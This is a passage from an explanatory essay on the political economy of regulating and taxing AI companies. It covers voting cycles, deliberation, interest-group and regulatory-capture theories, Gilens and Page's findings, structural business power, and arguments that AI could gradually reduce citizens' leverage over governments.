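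Mackie also objected that even if any single result might hide a manipulation, it does not follow that all results might. To show that someone had manipulated voters, Riker also needed to know what they really wanted, which he had said nobody could know. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009), Mackie discusses another reply, from Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn, who suggested that a vote can be fallible evidence of the common interest without defining it. On this view, a government that campaigned on an AI levy and won could claim some support for the levy, and more if polls and later elections gave similar results.

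### Shepsle on committees and rules

Laws are more stable than one would expect from McKelvey's theorem, and in 1979 Kenneth Shepsle, a former student of Riker's, offered an explanation. Legislatures divide subjects among committees and restrict amendments, which can force members to vote on one dimension at a time. In the earlier example, Ames wanted $40 billion in tax revenue and 40 days of testing, while Bell wanted twice the revenue and Cruz twice the testing. If one bill may change only the revenue and another only the testing period, the median legislator prevails on each, and the result is $40 billion and 40 days. No permitted amendment can beat that result, which political scientists call a structure-induced equilibrium.

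Bell and Cruz would both prefer $60 billion and 60 days, which the rules forbid them to propose. But they have two votes out of three, so they could try to change the rules. Riker raised this problem in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), and *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* treats it as the most important criticism of Shepsle's approach. People choose institutions too (Riker called them "congealed tastes"), and if they can see which policy a rule will produce, the losers will fight over the rule.

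Even if institutions are congealed tastes, they change slowly. Amending a constitution usually takes a larger majority than passing a bill, and legislators who weaken a committee today may want its protection after the next election. Shepsle's account therefore explains why an AI law might last for years even if some majority would prefer another one. The parties to a dispute over AI would also argue about which committee or level of government gets to decide, as Riker's objection implies.

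### Miller on why losers stay loyal

Nicholas Miller, another American political scientist, argued in 1983 that unstable majorities are good for democracy. In a society where people belong to many overlapping groups, someone who loses on one issue usually wins on another. He also argued that people in such a society rank policies in so many different ways that majority cycles should be common. Every law could then lose to some alternative, so people who lost on an issue could hope to win on it later. An AI company that lost a vote on licensing would have a reason to look for new allies instead of defying the law.

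Mackie thinks Miller's position is inconsistent. Miller accepted that voters who look ahead will usually keep policy near the centre of opinion, but if they do, cycles give little hope to anyone far from the centre. If cycles could instead move policy anywhere, small minorities could impose extreme laws, and that would anger more people than it reassured.

Losers can also return to power without a cycle. Mackie imagines five voters placed like the five dots on a die. The voter in the middle can form a majority with any two of the others, so there are six possible winning coalitions, but majority voting always favours the middle voter's policy. In real elections, recessions, wars and failed policies also change people's minds. If Miller is right, laws would also be less durable, because a company that can always hope to reverse a law has a reason to keep trying.

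### How often majority cycles occur

Early researchers calculated how often cycles occur by assuming that voters are equally likely to hold any ranking of the options. Under that assumption, a large electorate choosing among three options has no overall majority winner about 9% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of options grows. William Gehrlein did many of these calculations, and he and others also examined less random electorates, in which cycles can be much rarer. Real voters share many concerns, so their rankings are far from random.

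Ballots seldom show whether a cycle exists, because most voters mark only one name. In Romania's 2009 presidential election, the only head-to-head result in the official count was the run-off, in which Traian Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană by 50.3% to 49.7%. Kurrild-Klitgaard describes Warren Smith's analysis of campaign polls, from which Smith thought it more than 99% likely that the electorate had at least one cycle. The polls suggested that Crin Antonescu, who was eliminated in the first round, would have beaten Băsescu but lost to Geoană.

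Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox*, reviewed studies covering 265 elections, of which 25 (9.4%) had a cycle. That share may be too high, because researchers are more likely to write up an election if they find a cycle in it. Van Deemen considered the question "still unsettled".

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, avoided this bias by analysing every suitable election in an international survey project. Their data covered 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries, with 424,413 respondents. After each election, respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates from 0 to 10. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings, compared every pair of options, and resampled each election's data 10,000 times to see whether chance could have hidden a cycle.

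They found no cycle in any parliamentary election and one in a presidential election, in Peru in 2011. Even there, 74% of the redrawn samples had no cycle, and the cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They argue that cycles are rare because people like a party less the further it is from them on the left-right scale. Few voters rank the party in the middle last, so voters' preferences are close enough to single-peaked to prevent cycles.

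This is strong evidence against Riker's belief that cycles are nearly everywhere, at least when voters choose among parties. Cycles may be more common when they choose among policies. Most people can place a socialist and a conservative party on a line, but they may not agree on how to order federal licensing, state rules and a token tax. Legislatures are also harder to judge, because a few hundred members can have less evenly spread opinions than millions of voters, and their recorded votes may be strategic.

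Even when there is no cycle, the majority's favourite may not win. In countries with proportional representation, Barbaro and Kurella found that the party that would have beaten each of the others head to head came first in only 61% of elections, although it joined the government after 89%. In Mexico's presidential election of 2000, Vicente Fox won although he would have lost to each of the other candidates head to head, and the candidate who would have beaten them all came third.

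Riker's claim that different rules give different winners therefore holds up better than his claim about cycles, but the rules usually produce the same winner. According to *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025), McCune and McCune (2024) compared pairs of rules on American ranked-choice elections. Plurality and a version of the Borda count differed most often, and even they produced the same winner about 76% of the time.

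### Whether deliberation helps

If single-peaked preferences prevent cycles, discussion might help by getting people to see a choice in the same terms, even if they still disagree about the answer. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using nine Deliberative Polls on 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the future of the British monarchy and the sharing of property tax revenue among towns around New Haven, Connecticut. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing papers and invite them to a weekend of moderated small-group discussions and questions to experts. The participants then answer the original interview questions again.

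For each issue, List and colleagues found the left-to-right order of the options that fitted the most participants' rankings, and measured the share of participants whose rankings it fitted. This share rose by 10 percentage points on average. On the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, it rose by 13 points, with the largest gain on tax sharing in New Haven, from 52% to 80%. On the three most prominent issues, it hardly changed on average.

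Across the ten issues with data on knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among the rest. Learning may therefore have contributed to the rise, though people who learn easily may differ in other ways too. Participants' first choices became more scattered on nine of the 13 issues, so they did not simply come to agree.

Each of the 13 issues in these polls already had a majority winner before the discussion, so there were no cycles to resolve. The winner still changed on eight issues after the discussion. In two of the Texas polls, for example, it changed from building wind or solar plants to conserving energy. Ordinary polls may therefore not show a government what the public would choose after thinking about AI policy.

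Citizens' assemblies work on a similar principle but usually meet for longer and write recommendations. Members of an assembly on AI could rank a levy, a licensing law and a liability law, which would show whether a cycle exists. The results from the Deliberative Polls suggest holding the assembly before the subject becomes a familiar political quarrel. Its members would still not be the electorate. Ireland dealt with that difficulty in its abortion debate by holding a referendum. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended constitutional change in 2017, and 66% of voters approved a change the next year.

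Mackie warns that talking can also drive people apart. People who all want to end a war may be appalled to hear one another's reasons. The same could happen to supporters of an AI levy if some want to slow the technology down and others want a share of its profits.

### Whether voters have preferences to combine

Riker assumed that each voter ranks the options and doubted that any rule could combine those rankings fairly. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the American political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubted that most voters even have stable policy preferences. They drew on Philip Converse, who studied interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and found that many changed sides on policy questions almost as if at random. Achen and Bartels argued that people vote mainly out of loyalty to a social group or party, or because of how the economy has done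 lately, and often adopt the policy views of the party they already support. If so, a poll majority for taxing AI companies might consist partly of answers that people made up during the interview.

Their objection also threatens what Riker thought was left of democracy, because removing officials works as a check only if voters blame them for the right things. Achen and Bartels estimated that Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916 because of shark attacks that summer. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined many more attacks and found little evidence that they affect elections. The ratings Barbaro and Kurella studied follow ideology closely, but this doesn't refute Achen and Bartels, since loyal voters may adopt their party's ideology.

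James Fishkin, who developed the Deliberative Poll, replies more directly in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive* (2025). He argues that people's judgment deepens when they exchange reasons and weigh evidence, and that such discussion can reduce polarisation. On this view, unstable answers show that people have had little occasion to think about a question, not that they are unable to. But Fishkin's evidence comes from a few hundred participants at a time, while Achen and Bartels were describing the millions who vote without that kind of help.

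## The case that organised interests defeat large majorities

Even Fishkin accepts that most people have given little thought to most policies. The American economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that they have good reason for this. The book helped found public choice theory, the economic study of politics, which assumes that voters, politicians, officials and firms pursue their own aims.

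Suppose a voter would gain $1,000 if the better of two candidates won, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Working out which candidate is better is then worth a hundredth of a cent to her, which is less than the value of ten minutes spent reading. She takes more care over buying a car, because she gets the car she chooses. Economists call her inattention to politics rational ignorance.

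By the same arithmetic she shouldn't vote, yet most eligible Americans vote in presidential elections. Riker and Peter Ordeshook suggested in 1968 that people get satisfaction from doing their duty. That may explain turnout, but a sense of duty rarely makes a voter read a bill on model testing. Concern for other people weakens Downs's argument more. If the better candidate would make each of 330 million people $1,000 better off, and the voter values a stranger's dollar at one cent, an informed vote is worth about $330 to her, even after allowing for the small chance that it decides the election. Someone who thinks AI threatens everyone may therefore have good reason to study it. Downs's argument applies best to policies that people judge by their effect on their own finances.

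### Why small groups organise and large ones do not

Voters who know what they want still have to act together. Many political scientists once expected this to happen more or less automatically. Walker (1983), in *Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, attributes to David Truman the view that people who share a grievance become aware of it and form an association. The economist Mancur Olson rejected this view in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign costs C and is worth V to a whole group, a member who receives a fraction F of the benefit will pay for the campaign alone only if F × V is greater than C, and F is tiny in a large group.

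A hypothetical levy that collected $20 billion in equal shares from five frontier AI companies and divided it equally among 330 million US residents would cost each company $4 billion and give each resident about $60. Cutting the levy's chance of passing by one percentage point would save the companies a combined $200 million on average, so a campaign that achieved this for less would pay for itself.

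The residents together have just as much at stake. They could match a $200 million campaign for about 61 cents each, which is also roughly what each would gain from every percentage point they added to the levy's chances. But a resident who gives a dollar pays all of it and receives one 330-millionth of what it gains for the public. The free-rider problem is that she gets her $60 if the levy passes whether or not she gave, so she can leave the campaign to others, who can reason the same way.

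The companies face a milder version of the free-rider problem. If one company paid for the whole $200 million campaign, it would save only $40 million for each percentage point the campaign took off the levy's chances, because the other four would get the rest of the benefit. Paying alone would be worthwhile only if the campaign cut those chances by more than five points. But with only five companies, they can meet, split the bill and notice who hasn't paid.

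Olson thought most large groups survived by offering members something that outsiders can't have. A farmers' association might sell its members cheap insurance and lobby with the proceeds. In the 1980s, Walker found that many American groups relied on foundations, government agencies or wealthy donors instead of their members' dues. Wealthy donors also support many of the groups that campaign for AI safety rules. A large and scattered public can therefore have advocates despite Olson's logic, though those advocates may pursue their donors' priorities.

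### Regulation as something an industry acquires

Organised companies can ask the government for more than the defeat of a tax. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler described politics as a kind of market. In his account, a party needs votes and resources, and an industry can supply both in exchange for the use of the state's power to compel. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, meaning the steering of a law or regulator away from the public's interest and towards the industry's. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

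Stigler listed four favours an industry might seek: cash, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and price controls that stop its members from undercutting one another. He thought powerful industries often avoided cash because new firms would enter the industry to share it. US oil refiners, for example, had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although by his figures $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

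Stigler thought voters seldom prevent such arrangements because elections give everyone the same vote on everything, however much they care. A representative who refuses special treatment to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while the people she has protected hardly notice. But Stigler expected democracies to carry out the strongly felt preferences of majorities, and many strongly felt preferences of minorities, while disregarding the weak preferences of both. Under his theory, a majority that cared intensely about AI could therefore win.

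Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits on four-wheel trucks where farms had more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (which made trucks less of a threat to the railways) and where roads were better. Those three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits. But legislators serving the public would also keep heavy trucks off poor roads, so part of this pattern would appear even without pressure from farmers or railways.

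Stigler also examined when states began to license 11 occupations, from barbers to dentists. He expected earlier licensing where an occupation was larger and more concentrated in cities. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, and he admitted that the results "are not robust". In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising account of regulation but found significant weaknesses in it and its evidence. Even an essay in ProMarket, published by a University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article, starting with overclaiming.

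Another Chicago economist, Sam Peltzman, developed a less absolute theory in 1976. He argued that a politician who wants votes will rarely give one side everything, because the last concession to an industry loses her more support than it gains. Suppose a legislator is choosing the size of an AI levy. The first $5 billion wins her 6,000 votes, and the next three steps of $5 billion win 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000. The companies put up with a small levy but fight a large one, so the four steps lose her 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 7,000 votes. She stops at $10 billion. But if the companies can turn the choice into $20 billion or nothing, she chooses nothing, because the full levy loses her 14,000 votes and wins 13,000.

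Someone who wanted a $20 billion levy would see a $10 billion one as capture, while others would see it as ordinary compromise. Peltzman's theory explains the split but can't show who is right. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he has also noted that rules such as those on US drug safety may do good on balance and still favour large firms, because large firms can better afford to comply.

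### The cost of the fight

A political fight uses up resources no matter who wins. Economists in the 1950s measured the harm from monopoly by the trade that high prices prevent, and they treated the extra money customers paid as a transfer rather than a loss. By that measure the harm looked tiny, at 0.07% of national output in one estimate for the United States. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that such estimates left out what firms spend to obtain and keep their privileges. He explains in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003) that if a firm can gain a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99, it will do so, and its accounts will show a profit of only $1.

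Organised interests can spend resources to obtain income through political favour instead of production. Tullock compared this with theft, which wastes the efforts of thieves and the precautions of their victims, in addition to any damage done. Two journals rejected his paper as wrong, and a third rejected it in a letter signed by Stigler, who thought its ideas were already well known. In 1974 Anne Krueger gave the activity its present name, rent-seeking.

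Tullock later put such contests into mathematical form. Suppose the companies spend x billion dollars fighting the $20 billion levy, its supporters spend y billion, and the companies win with probability x/(x + y). The companies then choose x to maximise

20x/(x + y) − x,

and the supporters, if they can act as one, face the same problem with x and y exchanged. The companies' best choice satisfies 20y/(x + y)² = 1. By symmetry both sides spend the same amount, so x = y = 5. They use up $10 billion between them, and the levy still has a 50% chance, just as it would if each side had spent a dollar.

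If the supporters can't organise, the companies can win cheaply. When the supporters spend only $1 million (y), the companies do best by spending about $140 million, which gives them a 99% chance of winning. Low political spending is therefore poor evidence that a company lacks influence, since it may mean that the company faced little opposition.

### How companies influence officials

Money is the most visible form of influence. Companies and their managers can give to candidates, pay for advertising or fund research that supports their case. AI investors and executives also back super PACs, US political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them.

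Information may matter more for AI, because most of the people who can judge a model's dangers work for the companies. A company can benefit from this without lying, by describing the costs of a rule in detail and leaving officials to work out the benefits themselves.

Companies can also influence officials through their career prospects. Stigler suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, which lets an industry reward a congressman by hiring his firm. Today's critics worry more about regulators who hope to work for the companies they supervise. But that ambition may also make a regulator stricter, because writing a demanding rule makes her valuable to every company that has to comply with it.

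Officials can also come to see the world as the industry does. If they spend their working lives with a company's engineers, they may adopt the engineers' sense of which rules are practical and which risks are far-fetched, even if they expect no reward. This is very hard to detect, because an official persuaded by good arguments behaves the same way. It is also hard to prevent without cutting off the conversations officials need to write workable rules.

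### Whether rival groups restrain one another

The economist Gary Becker, also at Chicago, drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar assumptions in 1983. When one group gains at another's expense, the losers have a reason to resist, and they resist harder when the policy is wasteful. Suppose a tax break is worth $1 billion to AI companies but costs everyone else $1.5 billion. The losers have 50% more at stake than the winners, so they would resist it more than if it cost them $1.05 billion. Wasteful policies should therefore tend to lose to efficient ones, and a safety rule that prevents far more harm than it costs should have an advantage.

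That advantage may be too small to matter. In Becker's theory, the pressure a group exerts also depends on how well it controls free riding, and $1.5 billion spread over 330 million people is about $4.50 each. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando tested another part of the theory on US decisions about which species to list as endangered. The groups responded to what they stood to gain or lose, but Ando found no support for Becker's assumption that they also react to one another's pressure.

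### Why companies spend so little on politics

If policy is for sale, its price seems strangely low. Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) updated it. Defence contractors and people connected with them gave about $13 million in the 2000 election, while the US government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts that year. Companies give to candidates through political action committees (PACs), which collect voluntary donations, mostly from managers. The average PAC gift was $1,700, although the law allowed $10,000, and 40% of the 500 largest US companies had no PAC.

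Published estimates imply that the sugar industry's $192,000 in contributions in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that if such returns were really available, companies would give much more, until the returns fell. They conclude that most political giving is closer to charity than to investment. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the nearly $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections, and the average donor gave $115.

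They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor. They then ran their own tests on House members' votes from 1978 to 1994, using a 100-point score that measures agreement with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. In a standard analysis, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most two points, while a change in the member's party was associated with a change of more than 30. When they followed individual members over time, the effect of contributions disappeared.

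This is good evidence that companies do not usually buy individual votes, but weaker evidence against other kinds of influence. If a committee chair quietly drops a bill, there is no vote to study. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found in 1990 that contributions were associated with more committee work by members who already agreed with the donors. Money can also buy access. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, and senior officials took part three to four times as often when the request described the constituents as donors. The figures from 2000 also predate super PACs, which court decisions made possible in 2010.

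The hypothetical $200 million campaign against the levy looked profitable because it needed to shift the odds by only one percentage point. Nobody knows whether it would shift them that much. If companies doubt it, that would help explain why they spend so little.

### Whether majorities lose in practice

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page avoided the problem of missing votes by comparing public opinion with what the government eventually did. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about whether Americans favoured a particular policy change. For each question, Gilens estimated support among people with the median income and, as a proxy for the rich, among people at the 90th percentile, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. He and his assistants also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change,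 and whether the government adopted it within four years.

The table gives their estimates of how strongly each set of preferences predicts adoption. They scaled every measure to run from 0 to 1.

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | Considered together | With the groups separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| All interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 | – |
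| Business groups | – | – | 0.43 |
| Mass-membership groups | – | – | 0.24 |

Gilens and Page find that average citizens have almost no influence once the affluent and interest groups are taken into account, though they seem to have plenty when considered alone. With the other groups held neutral, a policy's chance of adoption rises from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rises from 20% to 80%, and from 16% to 47% as interest groups move from strong opposition to strong support. It stays at about 30% however much average citizens support the policy. Business groups have more effect than mass-membership groups mainly because about twice as many of them take part in each issue. Individually, the two kinds of group are about equally influential.

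Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time, compared with about 30% for changes favoured by narrow majorities. The government was least likely to adopt proposals that both the affluent and the interest groups opposed, and most of those were tax increases. Going by this record, an AI tax that 74% of voters support is more likely to fail than to pass.

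Critics have argued that the average citizen does better than this suggests. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical test tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens, because their preferences are so closely correlated with those of the affluent (0.78, where 1 is a perfect match) that the two effects are hard to separate. The model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

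Gilens and Page anticipated the point about agreement. They used the phrase "democracy by coincidence" for cases where citizens get what they want only because powerful people happen to want it too, which leaves citizens unprotected when the powerful want something else. They noted that the disagreements involved important subjects, including taxes, trade and corporate regulation. They also expected people at the 90th percentile of income to hold views closer to those of average citizens than the truly wealthy do, so their figures could understate the influence of great wealth.

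The 53% figure is hard to reconcile with domination by the rich, although it treats a two-point gap between the classes the same as a 30-point gap. But it doesn't affect the estimate for interest groups, which matters more for AI because companies may be able to block policies that both the middle class and the rich support. The interest-group estimate could also mislead, because groups may choose to fight where they expect to win. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues examined 98 issues before Congress in much more detail and found only a modest tendency for the side with more resources to prevail.

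### How well AI companies fit the theory

AI companies are a clear example of Olson's small group with large stakes, because there are only a handful of them and one law could cost each of them billions. They also benefit from the scarcity of expertise. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes how lawmakers who lack expertise turn for help to the firms they mean to regulate.

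Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses Olson and Stigler to argue against new AI statutes. He expects large technology companies to shape any such law to suit themselves and would rather have courts apply existing law on fraud, contracts and negligence. But companies organised well enough to shape a statute can also block one. In Gilens and Page's data, most of the interest groups involved opposed the proposed change in 55% of cases and supported it in 36%. The absence of an AI statute could therefore be as much a product of industry influence as a bad statute would be. Large companies can also better afford long lawsuits than most people who might sue them.

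Other features of the industry fit the theory less well. Gilens and Page argue that business has an advantage partly because business groups rarely take opposing sides on an issue. But AI companies do disagree in public. Anthropic, for example, endorsed California's 2025 law on frontier models while several technology trade groups opposed it. Officials can use one company's experts to check another's claims. However, companies that disagree about safety testing may all oppose a levy, so Olson's argument is probably stronger for taxing AI companies than for regulating them.

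Voters also give AI more attention than most industrial policy when they judge politicians. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider thought business tended to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict was narrow and few people were watching. Attention may not be enough for citizens to win, though. Gilens and Page studied questions that pollsters had thought worth asking, and majorities of 80% still lost more often than they won. Voters may also notice whether a candidate supports regulating AI but miss an amendment that raises a computation threshold, which gives companies a reason to accept the bill and fight for the amendment.

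## The case that governments depend on the companies they would control

In Olson's and Stigler's theories, companies have to lobby for what they want. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Market as Prison" (1982) that business would limit what governments do even if no company lobbied.

A government can order a company to stop dumping waste in a river, but in a market economy it can't order anyone to build a factory or hire more staff. Owners do these things when they expect them to be profitable. If a reform makes investment look less attractive, they invest less, and unemployment rises or growth slows. This happens even if the owners don't coordinate or want to punish anybody. Voters blame the government, so officials drop such reforms before anyone objects. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of doubling the minimum wage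 overnight. Some voters would like the idea, but parties don't attempt it because they expect unemployment and an exodus of capital. Lindblom concluded that although democracies had arisen only alongside markets, no market society could become fully democratic.

This kind of structural power depends on what officials expect. A finance minister who believes that a levy would drive an AI company abroad will drop it even if the belief is wrong, so companies have a reason to appear ready to leave. According to Good Authority, a political science site, the Swedish industrialist Jacob Wallenberg warned before an election that entrepreneurs might leave the country. Such a public warning is close to lobbying. In Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America*, the political scientist Tasha Fairfield distinguishes instrumental power, which is business's capacity for political action, from the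 power that comes from investment decisions. She found that business groups in Latin America varied a good deal in how well they kept tax increases off the agenda or blocked them.

Business also loses more often than Lindblom's theory would suggest. In *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, Culpepper (2015) sees this problem in much of the older research. Between 1970 and 1972, for example, the US Congress passed major laws on clean air, workplace safety and consumer products. David Vogel, one of Lindblom's critics, argued that American business tends to lose when people feel secure about the economy and to win when they are worried about it.

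Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, found a pattern that fits Vogel's view. In 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984, governments tended to cut corporate taxes when business investment was low, especially during economic crises, but the effect was small. Some of them may have cut taxes to revive a weak economy, which they might have done even if business had no political power.

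### Taxing capital without losing investment

Lindblom's argument assumes that reforms which cost owners money also discourage them from investing. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), Przeworski and Wallerstein tested this assumption with a mathematical model. They found that a government could divide consumption between workers and owners almost however it liked, and private investment would continue, as long as the tax fell on the income that owners don't invest.

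Suppose a company has made $100 million. Its owners can take the money out now, or invest it for a year at a return of 10% and take out $110 million. They pay tax only on what they take out.

| Tax rate this year | Tax rate next year | Owners keep if they take it out now | Owners keep if they invest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | $80 million | $88 million |
| 50% | 50% | $50 million | $55 million |
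| 20% | 50% | $80 million | $55 million |

The higher tax makes the owners poorer, but as long as the rate stays the same, investing for a year still gives them 10% more. If the return is r and the tax rates are t₁ this year and t₂ next year, investing multiplies what they keep by (1 + r)(1 − t₂)/(1 − t₁). The tax terms cancel out when the two rates are equal. An ordinary 50% tax on each year's profit, with no relief for investment, would instead cut the owners' return from 10% to 5%.

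The last row of the table shows that governments again depend on owners when owners expect a tax increase. Owners who expect the rate to rise from 20% to 50% do better to take their money out at once. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that a tax that does no harm once it is in force can still reduce investment while people are waiting for it.

Taxes on AI companies are popular and legislatures are slow, so the wait could be long. Three years of a bill sitting in committee might do more damage than the tax itself. A government can avoid that damage by passing the tax quickly or backdating it to the day of the announcement, though owners may then worry about another surprise tax. The design is also a poor way to raise money soon, because an AI company that spends more than it brings in would pay nothing. The example also assumes that the owners can't escape the tax by moving abroad.

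### Why companies may not believe a promise

Even a government that wants to keep taxes low may not be able to convince investors that it will. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt campus of AI data centres costs about $41 billion. If a campus earned $60 billion above its running costs over its lifetime, and the government promised to tax those earnings at 20%, the company would keep $48 billion. Before interest, that is $7 billion more than the campus cost, so the company would build it if it trusted the promise.

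The government could then raise the rate to 60%. The company would keep $24 billion and lose $17 billion on the whole project, but it would go on running the campus, because closing it would forfeit the $24 billion without recovering the $41 billion. A company that expects this doesn't build, and the government gets nothing instead of $12 billion. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the government would be better off if it could bind itself in advance not to raise the rate.

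*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) quotes the economic historian Edith Penrose, who wrote in 1976 that governments had repeatedly renegotiated their early concessions to foreign oil companies, always in their own favour. Almost all oil-exporting developing countries went on to seize foreign companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976.

A government has less to gain from breaking a tax promise to the owner of a data centre than to the owner of an oil field. About two thirds of the cost of a data centre campus is computing equipment, which the company must keep replacing as chips improve. A government that broke its promise would soon be taxing obsolete machines, and it would need the same companies to invest again. It can make the promise firmer with a long-term contract, a treaty or a constitutional limit, but such guarantees make mistakes harder to correct and bind later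 majorities that never agreed to them.

### What the US government stands to lose

American officials have reason to worry about losing AI investment and the stock-market gains tied to it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about 2.5% of US GDP, or $840 billion a year. Seven companies involved in the buildout have accounted for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched in 2022.

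Furman, an American economist, then used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would look without the boom. The buildout alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Together, the buildout and the stock market gains have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The effects are small mainly because companies import most of the equipment. The boom also pushes up interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. If the buildout and the AI stock gains both vanished, the model predicts that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession.

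If these effects are roughly proportional, a tax that shrank the boom by a tenth would lower GDP by about 0.06%, a mild punishment by Lindblom's standards. Furman warns that the estimate comes from a single model. It also leaves out any productivity gains from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that these gains appear small so far.

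However, officials may react more to $840 billion and falling share prices than to a simulation, and the stakes could grow. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending on the buildout will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway or telecommunications booms took. Five large technology companies will probably spend more on it in 2026 than their operations bring in, so they increasingly rely on outside money. Banks, private lenders and property investors that put money into data centres also have a reason to oppose anything that might leave those centres idle.

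The US government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That year Anthropic also released models built for national security agencies to use in work such as intelligence analysis. Once an agency has approved a model for classified work and built software around it, the model is hard to replace. Buying from several companies reduces this dependence, but it doesn't help the government much when all of them oppose the same rule.

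### The argument from competition with China

Officials may also hold back from regulating because they fear that China will overtake the United States in AI. If a safety rule delays American models and China has no such rule, the argument goes, the United States gives up military and economic advantages and gets little safety in return. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this kind of rivalry to also push states into adopting AI quickly, because a state that relies on people for defence or economic planning could fall behind one that hands more of the work to machines.

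Fear of China is a better argument against slow or costly rules than against regulation in general. A two-week test before release would use up a two-week lead over China, but only a small part of a six-month one. A tax on income that companies don't invest need not slow research. Since 2023, China itself has required security assessments for many AI services offered to the public. A government that thinks AI will decide its military future also has a strong reason to control the companies that make it, starting with how well they protect their models from theft.

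### A state that needs its citizens less

In Lindblom's account, officials fear a slump because voters would punish them for it, so citizens still have some power. Kulveit and colleagues describe how citizens could gradually lose that power without a coup or any sudden seizure of control by AI systems. They argue that governments serve people partly because people vote, and partly because the state can't function without them. Workers pay most of the taxes, soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and officials can use their judgment when they apply the law.

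If AI did most of the work people do now, the state would draw more of its revenue from AI profits and have less reason to invest in its citizens' skills. It could monitor and suppress protests with machines that wouldn't refuse orders. AI systems could draft and help interpret laws until few people understood the rules they lived under. Elections might continue, but politicians would lose less by ignoring the results.

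Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people are productive or can threaten those in power. When AI makes people unproductive, they argue, the return on schools and welfare disappears. Parents may still want a human teacher, but the government no longer gains anything by paying for one. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about three quarters of its revenue from oil.

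On this view, a successful AI tax could damage democracy. If it came to fund most government spending, any threat to the AI companies' profits would also threaten funding for pensions, hospitals and the army.

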